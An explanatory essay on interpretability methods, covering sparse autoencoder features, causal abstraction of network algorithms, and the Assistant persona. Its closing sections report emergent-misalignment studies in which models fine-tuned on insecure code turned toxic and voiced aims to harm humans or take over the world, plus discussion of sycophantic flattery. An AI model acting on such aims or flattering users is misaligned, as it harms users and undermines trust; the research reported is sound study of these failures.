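Dictionary size works much like grain in a field study. A small dictionary groups inputs that a larger one separates, as with base64 text, and neither is wrong. But an ecologist who has counted plants in small plots can always add up the counts to get the coarse figures, while someone with a large dictionary may be unable to recover "starts with S" without knowing which specific features have absorbed part of it.

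Bricken and colleagues also found that features at one dictionary size may both split and merge to form the features at the next, so the groupings do not nest. They called this structure "more complex than a tree". They still conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of true features, and that smaller dictionaries summarize this set. If so, researchers would not need to worry much about finding the correct size.

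### Swapping features between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find canonical units. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling the number of features each time from 768 to 98,304. They also used two existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 features.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" introduces stitching, a method that adds features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the added feature supplied information the smaller dictionary lacked, whereas a rise means the combined dictionary is counting the same information twice. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the paper sorts the features by similarity. For GPT-2, it classes a feature as new if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7.

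Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were new by this standard, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure". Adding the new features to the dictionary of 768 reduced its error by almost 10 percent, so the small dictionary had missed information and not just described it coarsely. The other features could replace groups of similar ones in the smaller dictionary, which usually meant that fewer features were active at once. Leask and colleagues moved step by step from 768 features to 12,288 by adding and swapping features, and they could do the same between the two Gemma dictionaries. They had to lower the similarity threshold to 0.4 for Gemma, so the number of features counted as new depends partly on their judgment.

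Their figures also show no natural dictionary size. The reconstruction error for GPT-2 fell with every doubling of the dictionary, by 18 percent at the first and 6 percent at the last, without a sharp bend. They measured sufficiency by replacing the model's activations with reconstructions and checking how much of its ability to predict text survived, compared with setting the activations to zero. Sufficiency also rose gradually, from 91.5 percent with the smallest dictionary to 98 percent with the largest.

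### Breaking features into parts

Leask and colleagues suspected that many features in large dictionaries were combinations of simpler ones. If a network represents three colors and three shapes, a dictionary of six features can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a feature for every combination, so it needs only one feature per object. Although the network's own features are the three colors and three shapes, the sparsity penalty favors the dictionary of nine.

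To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the directions in the GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, versus 20 percent by chance. The parts also closely resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

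This is good evidence that the features of large dictionaries are not atomic, but it does not show that their parts are atomic. The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the list of parts leaves out a good deal of "Einstein". Leask and colleagues also had to choose the size of the meta-SAE, and another size might have produced different parts. The experiment also does not show whether GPT-2 itself uses "Einstein" as a unit or assembles it from the parts for scientists and Germany.

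They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose the one that suits the task. In their tests on eight sets of labeled text, such as product reviews, the best size for predicting the label from a single feature varied between sets. On this evidence, no dictionary size is best for every purpose. They remain unsure whether canonical units exist and suggest that other methods might find them.

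### A case for atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that canonical units may exist after all. They assume that every activation is exactly *Az*, where the columns of *A* are the true feature directions and *z* has at most *K* nonzero entries. They prove that any dictionary smaller than *A* that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least 2*K* features at once, provided the true directions are distinct enough and the features occur in enough combinations.

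For example, they imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes "sidewalktree" and another new word, "nosidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient.

They also prove that, under suitable conditions, a dictionary too small to hold all the features recovers the most common ones, and larger dictionaries add rarer ones, so features in small dictionaries should persist in larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70 percent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072. When they trained dictionaries on different collections of text, 26 to 59 percent of the features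 matched.

Their theory predicts that general features lost through splitting will return in larger dictionaries, and they found examples in features for word prefixes, places and species. If this holds widely, dictionary size is less closely tied to the features' level of detail than it first appears, because a large enough dictionary would contain both general and specific features.

Leask and colleagues' finding that small dictionaries miss features fits this theory well. Their composite features are harder to reconcile with it, though Peng and colleagues stress that the guarantee requires a suitable limit on how many features are active at once. Researchers would still have to choose that limit. The theorem assumes that basic features exist, so it cannot show that they do. That evidence has to come from the matches, and about 30 percent of the features in the small dictionaries did not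 persist. It is also uncertain whether the result carries over to models that generate text.

### Changing only the random seed

An SAE starts training with random numbers, determined by a number called the seed. If an SAE discovers a network's own units, the seed should not matter. Encouragingly, Leask and colleagues found that 94 percent of features had a close match in another GPT-2 dictionary of the same size.

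Paulo and Belrose found much less agreement in larger TopK dictionaries. They matched the features of two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder and once by decoder, and counted a pair as shared only if both methods matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Pythia 160M, a small research model, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features shared 42 percent of their features. For the larger Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 features shared 30 percent. Across nine Pythia dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35 percent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

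At least one unshared feature was more than noise. It clearly responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and it had no real counterpart in the other dictionary. Overlap also fell as dictionaries grew, whereas one would expect it to rise if large dictionaries converged on the true features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space rather than a list of the features that a model truly uses.

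### Which features recur

An average overlap does not show whether the recurring features are the important ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They called a feature stable if it recurred in at least 95 percent of the other dictionaries and unstable if it recurred in at most 5 percent. About 52 percent of features were stable and 10 percent unstable, under a looser matching standard than Paulo and Belrose used.

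The stable features carried most of the useful signal. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some of them from the reconstructions and, in a separate test, removed four times as many unstable features, because those are active less often. Removing the unstable features barely affected the reconstruction or the model's next-token predictions, but removing the stable ones did much more damage. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, punctuation and capital letters, while stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and groups of related meanings.

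A comparison with an untrained network strengthens the case that stable features reflect something the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatically written explanations of its features could still score well, so a plausible explanation is poor evidence that a feature is real.

The amount of agreement depends heavily on the kind of SAE.

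| Kind of SAE | Average features active | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of *f* | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK trained at several values of *k* | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The type with the largest number of stable features gives the worst reconstruction, and the type with the smallest number gives the best. Choosing among them partly means trading agreement against sufficiency. The first row also helps explain why Leask and colleagues, who used a sparsity penalty for GPT-2, found much more overlap than Paulo and Belrose.

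### More data and better methods

More training makes dictionaries more alike, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features leveled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of TopK dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2 percent with 5 million tokens to 17 percent with 25 million and 29 percent with 50 million. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference's with far less data than that. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary's features are repeatable.

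These percentages may overstate how well features would recur from different seeds. In two of the three examples that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched features are in the same position in both dictionaries, which would be unlikely unless the two runs started from the same random numbers.

Some of the disagreement comes from the encoder, which has to estimate the strength of every feature in a single step. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) instead solved a separate optimization problem for each activation. Across four vision and language settings, this made the dictionaries 17.6 percent more consistent between seeds, and the feature strengths 35.9 percent more consistent, than the average of six kinds of SAE. On artificial data, the method recovered the true features almost perfectly.

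So seed dependence does not show that a network has no units of its own. A more powerful search method might increase agreement between runs, but Bricken and colleagues had deliberately avoided such methods because they might recover features that the network itself cannot access. The runs would then agree on features the network does not use.

### Recurring subspaces as a natural level

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features lie in a region of activation space that recurs across runs. The region's main directions in one dictionary accounted for another dictionary's unstable features nearly as well as for its own. The researchers suggest that different runs often produce different axes for the same subspace, much as one surveyor might measure north and east while another measures northeast and northwest.

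They reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in a space of 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in directions throughout the space, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The 80 recurred in nearly every run, but the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs still recovered roughly the same plane, so here the plane is a better unit of description than any single direction an SAE finds in it.

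In GPT-2, the case for subspaces is weaker. The unstable features spread over about 60 percent of the dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for the stable ones. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60 percent of the variation in unrelated directions, so some overlap between runs is unavoidable. The region is also far too large to be a single unit. Describing an activation's position in it takes hundreds of numbers and discards little detail, and nobody has divided it into smaller subspaces that each recur and serve a function. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that shared subspaces explain every unstable feature.

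Recurring subspaces therefore improve agreement mainly for the features that matter least to the model's predictions. For the rest, single stable features are the better candidates. A description that uses stable features where they exist and small subspaces elsewhere might do better than either alone, but it would still have to pass the tests of separation and sufficiency. The subspaces that Saha and colleagues found by looking for given functions are a different kind of unit and might not match the recurring ones.

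### Dictionaries with several sizes at once

If no single size is right, one response is to use several. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries that nest like Russian dolls. For chosen sizes *m*₁ < *m*₂ < … < *m*ₙ, the main part of the loss is

Σᵢ ‖*x* − *x̂*ᵢ‖²,

where *x̂*ᵢ is the reconstruction from only the first *m*ᵢ features. The earliest features have to rebuild the activation without help, so they tend to be general, and later ones can add detail. A gap in "starts with S" would now raise the error of the smaller reconstructions, which have no "short" feature to fill it. Absorption fell considerably, at the cost of slightly worse reconstruction overall.

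This greatly reduces the harm from choosing a size that is too large, but the researcher still has to choose sizes, now several instead of one, and that choice influences which features count as general. Bussmann and colleagues either fixed the sizes before training or drew them at random from a distribution they had chosen.

Nesting also does not guarantee a real hierarchy. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) tested six kinds of SAE on vision models and found that nested dictionary sizes mostly produced abstract features with no clear hierarchy. Nested limits on the number of active features worked better. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not ensure the same features recur across runs.

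*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary by allowing a specific feature to be active only when its general "parent" is. Cao and colleagues show that the usual way of finding such pairs, which checks only whether the parent is active whenever the child is, can be badly misleading. It paired a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" with one for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time feature was also weakly active on the political words. Their method therefore also requires the parent's direction to help rebuild the child's concept. The resulting trees contained many more pairs that passed both checks, but also some that failed, and many features that were never active.

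Here too, the researcher decides how many layers the tree has and how many features go in each. A tree also gives each feature at most one parent, although Bricken and colleagues had found features that seemed to come from several. Researchers could test whether the levels belong to the network by training such dictionaries with different seeds and lists of sizes. If "starts with S" stayed above "short" in all of them, that ordering would probably come from the network. If features moved between levels whenever the sizes changed, the hierarchy would mostly reflect the researcher's choice of sizes.

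## When several algorithms fit the same network

Even if researchers agreed on a network's features, they would still have to find out what the network does with them. That means describing the network as an algorithm, which is the middle of Marr's three levels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect to find a unique explanation at this level. The claim that a model is "really" searching for the best way to reach some goal is also a claim about its algorithm.

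Researchers often use causal abstraction to test whether a network implements a simpler algorithm. The two match if intervening on one has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the other. Researchers want the result to be identifiable, meaning the evidence and criteria single out one explanation. But in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation, the usual criteria can accept thousands.

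### Swapping a sum between two inputs

In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. One hypothesis is that it first computes *a* = *x* + *y* and then *a* + *z*. Correct answers can't confirm this, because a network that started with *y* + *z* would give the same totals.

To test the hypothesis, a researcher proposes a map from the activations of a group of neurons to *a*, specifying which patterns stand for a sum of 0, a sum of 1, and so on. The researcher then chooses two inputs, a base such as (1, 2, 3) and a source such as (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, replacing the base's intermediate sum of 3 with the source's sum of 9 changes the final answer to 9 + 3 = 12.

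The researcher does the same in the network by running it on the source, recording the activations of the chosen neurons, and copying them into the same neurons while the network processes the base. If the hypothesis and the map are right, the network should output 12. This procedure, called an interchange intervention, is like measuring effective information in that it involves setting a system's internal state as well as observing it.

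Without the swap, the network would output 6 for the base and 15 for the source, so an output of 12 shows that the chosen neurons carry part of the source's information. But this pair of inputs cannot show which part. Each number in the source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base, so transferring the sum of any two numbers adds 6. A source whose three numbers each differ from their counterparts by a different amount would distinguish the hypotheses.

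| Numbers added first | Predicted output, source (4, 5, 6) | Predicted output, source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* and *y* | 12 | 13 |
| *y* and *z* | 12 | 16 |
| *x* and *z* | 12 | 15 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the match to hold for every pair of inputs. If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so in larger problems researchers test a sample *D* of the pairs. They report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps where the network and the algorithm give the same answer:

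accuracy = (1/|*D*|) Σ 1[*N*(*b*, *s*) = *A*(*b*, *s*)].

The sum runs over the pairs in *D*. *N*(*b*, *s*) is the network's output for base *b* after it receives the activations from source *s*, and *A*(*b*, *s*) is the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. The indicator 1[…] is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

A network can give the correct output for every input and still score below 100 percent. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that computes logical AND correctly for all four possible inputs. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, and the inputs form 16 ordered pairs, so there are 32 swaps. Six of them give the wrong result, for a score of 81.25 percent.

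The method can also tell networks apart. Geiger and colleagues tested two networks on logic problems about pairs of sentences. One, based on BERT, solved 88 percent of the hardest problems, and its internal states partly matched a tree-shaped algorithm for solving them. The other solved 46 percent, and its internal states showed no such match.

### A network that adds in several orders

Single neurons may be the wrong things to swap, as they were for Saha and colleagues' modules. Researchers therefore often use a reversible map φ to turn the activations *h* into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates, then use φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search adjusts φ to make as many swaps as possible succeed. It normally considers only rotations, so the swapped coordinates form a subspace of activation space.

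Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) used this procedure in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* on GPT-2 Small, which they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately, so the model had not yet added any of them. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. In the layers between, all three partial sums matched the model to some extent. The sum of the first two numbers matched best, probably because GPT-2 has no access to the third number when it processes the second.

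Pîslar and colleagues infer that the model represents different quantities for different inputs, and they propose explanations that switch between algorithms depending on the input. If they are right, the model uses more than one order, so there is no single order that it "really" uses.

They also found that the hypothesis "the model has already computed the total" scored perfectly in every layer, including the early ones where the model had not yet added any numbers. Swapping enough activations transfers all three numbers, and later layers then add them. So a perfect score shows that the swapped activations contain enough information to determine the total, but not that the model has computed it.

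### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations of one network can pass the usual tests. They trained tiny networks to compute Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are 0 or 1, so that they could list every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

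They tried both strategies that researchers commonly use. The first starts by finding a circuit in the network, a subset of the neurons and connections that gives the right answers on its own, and then interprets each neuron in it as a logic gate such as AND or OR. The second starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons where every swap gives the result that the algorithm predicts.

| Strategy | Where the algorithm is | Which algorithm it is |
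|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 85 perfect circuits | about 536 interpretations per circuit, 45,543 in all |
| Algorithm first | 159 perfect placements | both of the algorithms they tried |

The two columns show different kinds of ambiguity. One is about where the algorithm is carried out. Researchers may agree on the steps but disagree about which neurons perform them, and this matters to an engineer who wants to change one of the steps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under interventions does not determine where a network represents each variable. The other kind of ambiguity is about which algorithm the network runs, and here researchers may disagree about what the neurons compute even if they agree on which neurons are involved.

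Another XOR network that Méloux and colleagues examined shows how the second kind can arise. One of its neurons has a low activation when both inputs are 1, a higher one when both are 0, and the highest when exactly one input is 1. To interpret the neuron as a logic gate, a researcher has to choose a cutoff that divides these activations into 0 and 1. With a cutoff of 0.777, the neuron computes "not both", but with a cutoff of 0.987 it computes "exactly one", which is XOR, the function of the whole network.

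That ambiguity comes partly from allowing the neuron only two values, since a description with three values would include both readings. Some of the other interpretations of the same circuit differ only in how a gate would respond to a combination of values that never occurs. The count of 45,543 therefore exaggerates the number of substantially different explanations. Still, the algorithm-first strategy, which tests the intermediate steps by intervening on them, left some ambiguity. Four of 56 possible formulas for XOR passed its tests in this network.

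When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. This gives some hope that language models also have fewer explanations, because they have to use the same neurons for many tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can list all the explanations of a language model, so we don't know whether it has as many.

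The difficulty also affects more than one technique. Researchers usually find circuits with mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect passes through a given part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that mediation analysis is a special case of causal abstraction.

### When the map does the work

The ambiguity becomes total if φ can be as complicated as one likes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task, given five assumptions:

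- One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
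- The network gives the right answers.

These conditions are fairly mild. For example, text satisfies the first, and Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second if we ignore rounding.

The adding network shows why the theorem holds. Because the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover *x*, *y* and *z* from them, add *x* and *y* itself, and store the sum in its first coordinate and *z* in the others. After the swap, the coordinates stand for "a sum of 9 and a third number of 3", and φ⁻¹ can turn them into any activations that make the network output 12. The same method works for *y* + *z*, whatever the network actually does. The map performs the step that the explanation attributes to the network, much like a translation rule elaborate enough to find chess in any Game of Life grid.

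Sutter and colleagues also showed that a computer can learn such maps in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names repeat in the same order. Swapping its value between sentences with different orders should change the predicted name.

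Sutter and colleagues trained maps for several models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. With an eight-layer neural network as the map, swaps succeeded 100 percent of the time in untrained models with random weights. The two smallest models never learned the task after full training, yet the researchers could match them to the algorithm too. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes the network gives the right answers.

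Complicated maps don't always succeed, however. On a different task, the learned maps never matched a small network to one of the three algorithms, and accuracy stayed near 50 percent. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were not powerful enough.

### What linear maps assume

A linear map can only stretch, rotate and add up activations, so it is much less able to perform the algorithm on its own. For the largest Pythia model, linear maps became more accurate as the model's performance improved during training, and they were nearly perfect only at the end. When only linear maps are allowed, their accuracy again depends on what the network has learned.

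Researchers who adopt this restriction also assume that networks encode information linearly. If a network encodes a variable in some other way, a linear map may miss it, and researchers may wrongly reject the algorithm that the network runs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that encode information nonlinearly, using the size of the activation to indicate each symbol's position in a sequence. The paper reports no known case of this in a large language model, and researchers still use linear subspaces to study those models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, uses them to study how Llama adds.

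If any map between a network and an algorithm is allowed, every algorithm fits, but limiting the maps makes the result depend on an assumption about how networks encode information, which is part of what researchers hoped to learn. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. The choice of maps can also change where a variable seems to be. In a small network that compared pairs of objects, researchers using linear maps found the intermediate results much more easily in the first two layers than in the third, but with non-linear maps they found them almost equally well in all three.

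Linear maps can be misleading too, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They considered an absurd grammar rule in which "the man" takes a singular verb and "the woman" takes a plural one. No competent model of English follows this rule, but a model may have one direction that separates men from women and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, and a linear map can connect the two.

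Let *d* be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and suppose the model never uses *d* to choose a verb. Let *s* be −1 for both, since both nouns are singular, and suppose the model writes a plural verb whenever *s* is positive. Now choose the coordinates

*u* = *d* and *v* = *s* − *d*.

This map is linear and reversible, with *s* = *u* + *v*. For "man", *u* is −1 and *v* is 0. If a researcher copies *u* = 1 from "woman" and leaves *v* unchanged, *s* becomes 1 and the model writes "are". The swap has the effect the absurd rule predicts, but only because the researcher chose coordinates that tie *s* to *d*.

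*Parasite Features* reports maps that do this in a Pythia model with a billion weights, and a more worrying case in Llama 3.1 8B. Other researchers had plausibly suggested that a model adding two-digit numbers uses a variable for whether to carry a 1. If so, swapping in the variable's value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, while the model adds 27 and 64 should change its answer from 91 to 81. With a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, the paper identifies two directions where such swaps usually worked.

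Llama did not seem to rely on those directions for addition, though. Removing them reduced its accuracy from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.1. The researchers could also use the same information about carrying to change answers by amounts other than 10, which suggests that the connection between carrying and the answer came from the map. Models sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the small fall in accuracy is strong evidence, but not proof, that Llama does not rely on these directions.

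### Simple maps and new inputs

Researchers can prefer the simplest map that works. Sutter and colleagues' 2025 experiments give this some support, because simpler maps became sufficient as the model learned the task. Researchers can also repeat the search on a network with random weights and discount any score they can get there. But a preference for simplicity wouldn't rule out the map in the grammar example, which could hardly be simpler, and nobody has a principled rule for how much complexity to allow in exchange for a given gain in accuracy. Preferring the simplest circuit has a similar problem. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

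*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* proposes testing explanations on new inputs instead. The paper compares the 2025 theorem to an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a naive account of computation, almost any physical object runs almost any program. It accepts much of the conclusion, granting that a network does, in a minimal sense, implement every algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map lets people control the network in the algorithm's terms. But most of these algorithms explain little, because people usually want to know what a system will do in cases they have not seen.

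In the paper's example, a child sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether both pairs match or both differ. Suppose the child succeeds with shapes and faces. If the child first judges each pair and then compares the judgments, the same method should work for arrows that point up or down. But there is no reason to expect a map tailored to shapes and faces to work for arrows too. Sutter and colleagues found that their complicated maps failed to generalize in this way when tested on sentences with names that were not in the maps' training data.

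This is the right kind of test for questions about dispositions, but the new inputs have to differ in a relevant way. The misleading carry variable in Llama worked even on additions not used in the search, and only removing the two directions exposed it. Two algorithms may also make the same predictions about every new input anyone thinks to try.

### Accepting a family of explanations

The remaining option is to stop trying to choose one algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two algorithms equivalent as explanations if exactly the same networks implement both. Researchers can then ask whether two models share an explanation without having to write that explanation down.

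To estimate whether two models use the same algorithm, Sun and Toneva alter parts of one model that do not affect the task, which gives a variant with the same algorithm. They then check whether the variant's activations resemble the original's more than the second model's. If both models use the same algorithm, the original should be the closer match only about half the time. Their score, congruity, is near 1 in that case and near 0 if the original is always the closer match.

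One test used networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. There were 100 networks for each of six hand-written algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task with two names, which used language models, it averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families, although a few pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected.

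Sun and Toneva's definition brings back part of the dilemma, because it measures resemblance by how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into another. It also depends on how much detail an explanation includes. All networks with the same behavior are equivalent if the explanation specifies only inputs and outputs, but almost none are if it specifies every component and connection. They argue that a useful definition must be relative to a chosen level of detail. So a family of explanations can remove the ambiguity within a level, but it cannot determine which level to use.

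### Is the model really searching for a goal?

One explanation for a model's flattery is that the model considers several replies, estimates how much each would please the user, and gives the one with the highest estimate. Another is that the model has a collection of habits, such as praising any poem that a user says they wrote.

Researchers could look for *U* inside the model by finding activations that encode the estimates, swapping them between prompts and checking whether the choice of reply changes as predicted. If the map from activations to estimates were unrestricted, success would be no evidence that the model contains *U*, since the test might also succeed in a model with random weights. Even a linear map could mislead them by connecting a direction that separates insecure users from confident ones to another that increases praise, when the model itself never connects the two.

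The claim would be much better supported if the same simple map also predicted replies to users who say that praise annoys them, and if removing those activations left the model unable to adapt to such users. The explanation based on habits would also have to fail these tests. Even then, researchers might not know whether the model compares replies two at a time or scores them all at once, but "the model searches for the reply that will please the user" would be true either way. A claim about search can be correct without identifying a single algorithm, as long as every algorithm that passes the tests is a form of search.

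If search and habit both still fit the evidence, researchers can test cases where their predictions differ. The two explanations might predict the same behavior in all ordinary conversations but different behavior with a new kind of user, or different changes with further training. If they make the same predictions about everything the model would do, choosing between them doesn't change which dispositions the model has.

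A system can have a goal, in the sense of an outcome that explains and predicts its choices, without searching. Some chess programs play endgames by looking up the best move in a stored table, without comparing alternatives during the game. We can still predict their moves by assuming their goal is checkmate, and these predictions will be as accurate as they would be for a program that searches.

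## The Assistant character as the level for predicting behavior

We can predict a chess program's moves from its goal, whatever algorithm it runs, and we predict people's behavior from their character in a similar way. If you see a colleague hand extra change back to a cashier, you expect them to be honest in other matters. A language model's character might also let us predict its behavior, even in situations nobody has tested. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers trained a model to do one bad thing and it then started doing others.

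### From insecure code to harmful aims

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on coding tasks in which the assistant's answers contained security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also gave toxic answers to general questions, and some expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. "Emergent" here means that the harmful behavior appears without direct training, and is unrelated to Hoel's causal emergence. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

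Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The second control is more informative because it also contained insecure code, so the difference came from the apparent reason for writing it.

Training on other narrow behaviors had similarly broad effects. Models trained to give wrong answers to medical questions behaved harmfully in unrelated contexts. After learning to use archaic names for birds, models gave 38 as the number of US states, which was correct in the 1880s. Using old bird names is harmless, so an explanation of these results has to cover more than harmful behavior.

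### What sort of character would write this?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one explanation for all of these cases. During pre-training, a network learns to simulate many personas, because predicting what the people in a text will say requires keeping track of what they want and believe. Post-training then refines one of these personas, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say that many others had the idea before them.

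One way to predict what a model will learn from a training example is to ask what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. For instance, someone who slips vulnerabilities into a customer's code is probably not a competent and ethical assistant, and someone who uses archaic bird names probably lives in the 19th century.

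A strict version of this idea treats training as Bayesian updating. If *c* is a possible character for the Assistant, then

P(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, *c*) × P(*c* | *x*).

Suppose the network initially assigns a 98 percent probability to the Assistant being helpful, 1 percent to it being careless, and 1 percent to it being malicious. A helpful coder leaves a vulnerability 2 percent of the time, and a careless or malicious one does so 60 percent of the time. If the user asks for insecure code, all three write it 90 percent of the time.

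| Training examples of insecure code | Helpful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| One, unrequested | 62% | 19% | 19% |
| Two, unrequested | 5% | 47% | 47% |
| Two, requested | 98% | 1% | 1% |

The unrequested examples quickly make the helpful character improbable, but they do not distinguish carelessness from malice. How malicious the Assistant becomes therefore depends on how probable malice was beforehand compared with the alternatives, and nobody knows these probabilities for a real network. If the models had only become sloppy, the persona selection model could have explained that too. Emergent misalignment is thus consistent with the theory but not a very strong test of it.

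Training on insecure code also shows that a character's traits are hard to change one at a time. Traits other than coding can change too, which we wouldn't expect if the Assistant were a list of separate traits. By the test of separation, the whole character is a better unit than a single trait, at least for predicting the effects of this kind of training.

A model can change character without changing its goals. When the researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a remark about hiding its "secret goal", the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, then gave the user an ordinary, harmless answer. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training gave Claude this goal, which is a stock example in stories about AI takeover. Attributing the goal to the model would not help predict its answer. Likewise, a model that talks about taking over the world has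 that goal only if the goal also predicts what the model chooses to do.

### Inoculation prompting

The last row of the table describes inoculation prompting, in which developers keep the bad replies in the training data but change the prompts to ask for them. When researchers trained a model on the same examples of insecure code but explicitly requested insecure code in the prompts, the model did not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. The child learns to act, but would learn to bully if praised for real bullying.

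This is a better test than the original result because the replies are the same in both cases. If insecure code led to malice simply because the network produces both with the same machinery, the request should make little difference, whereas the persona selection model predicts a large difference.

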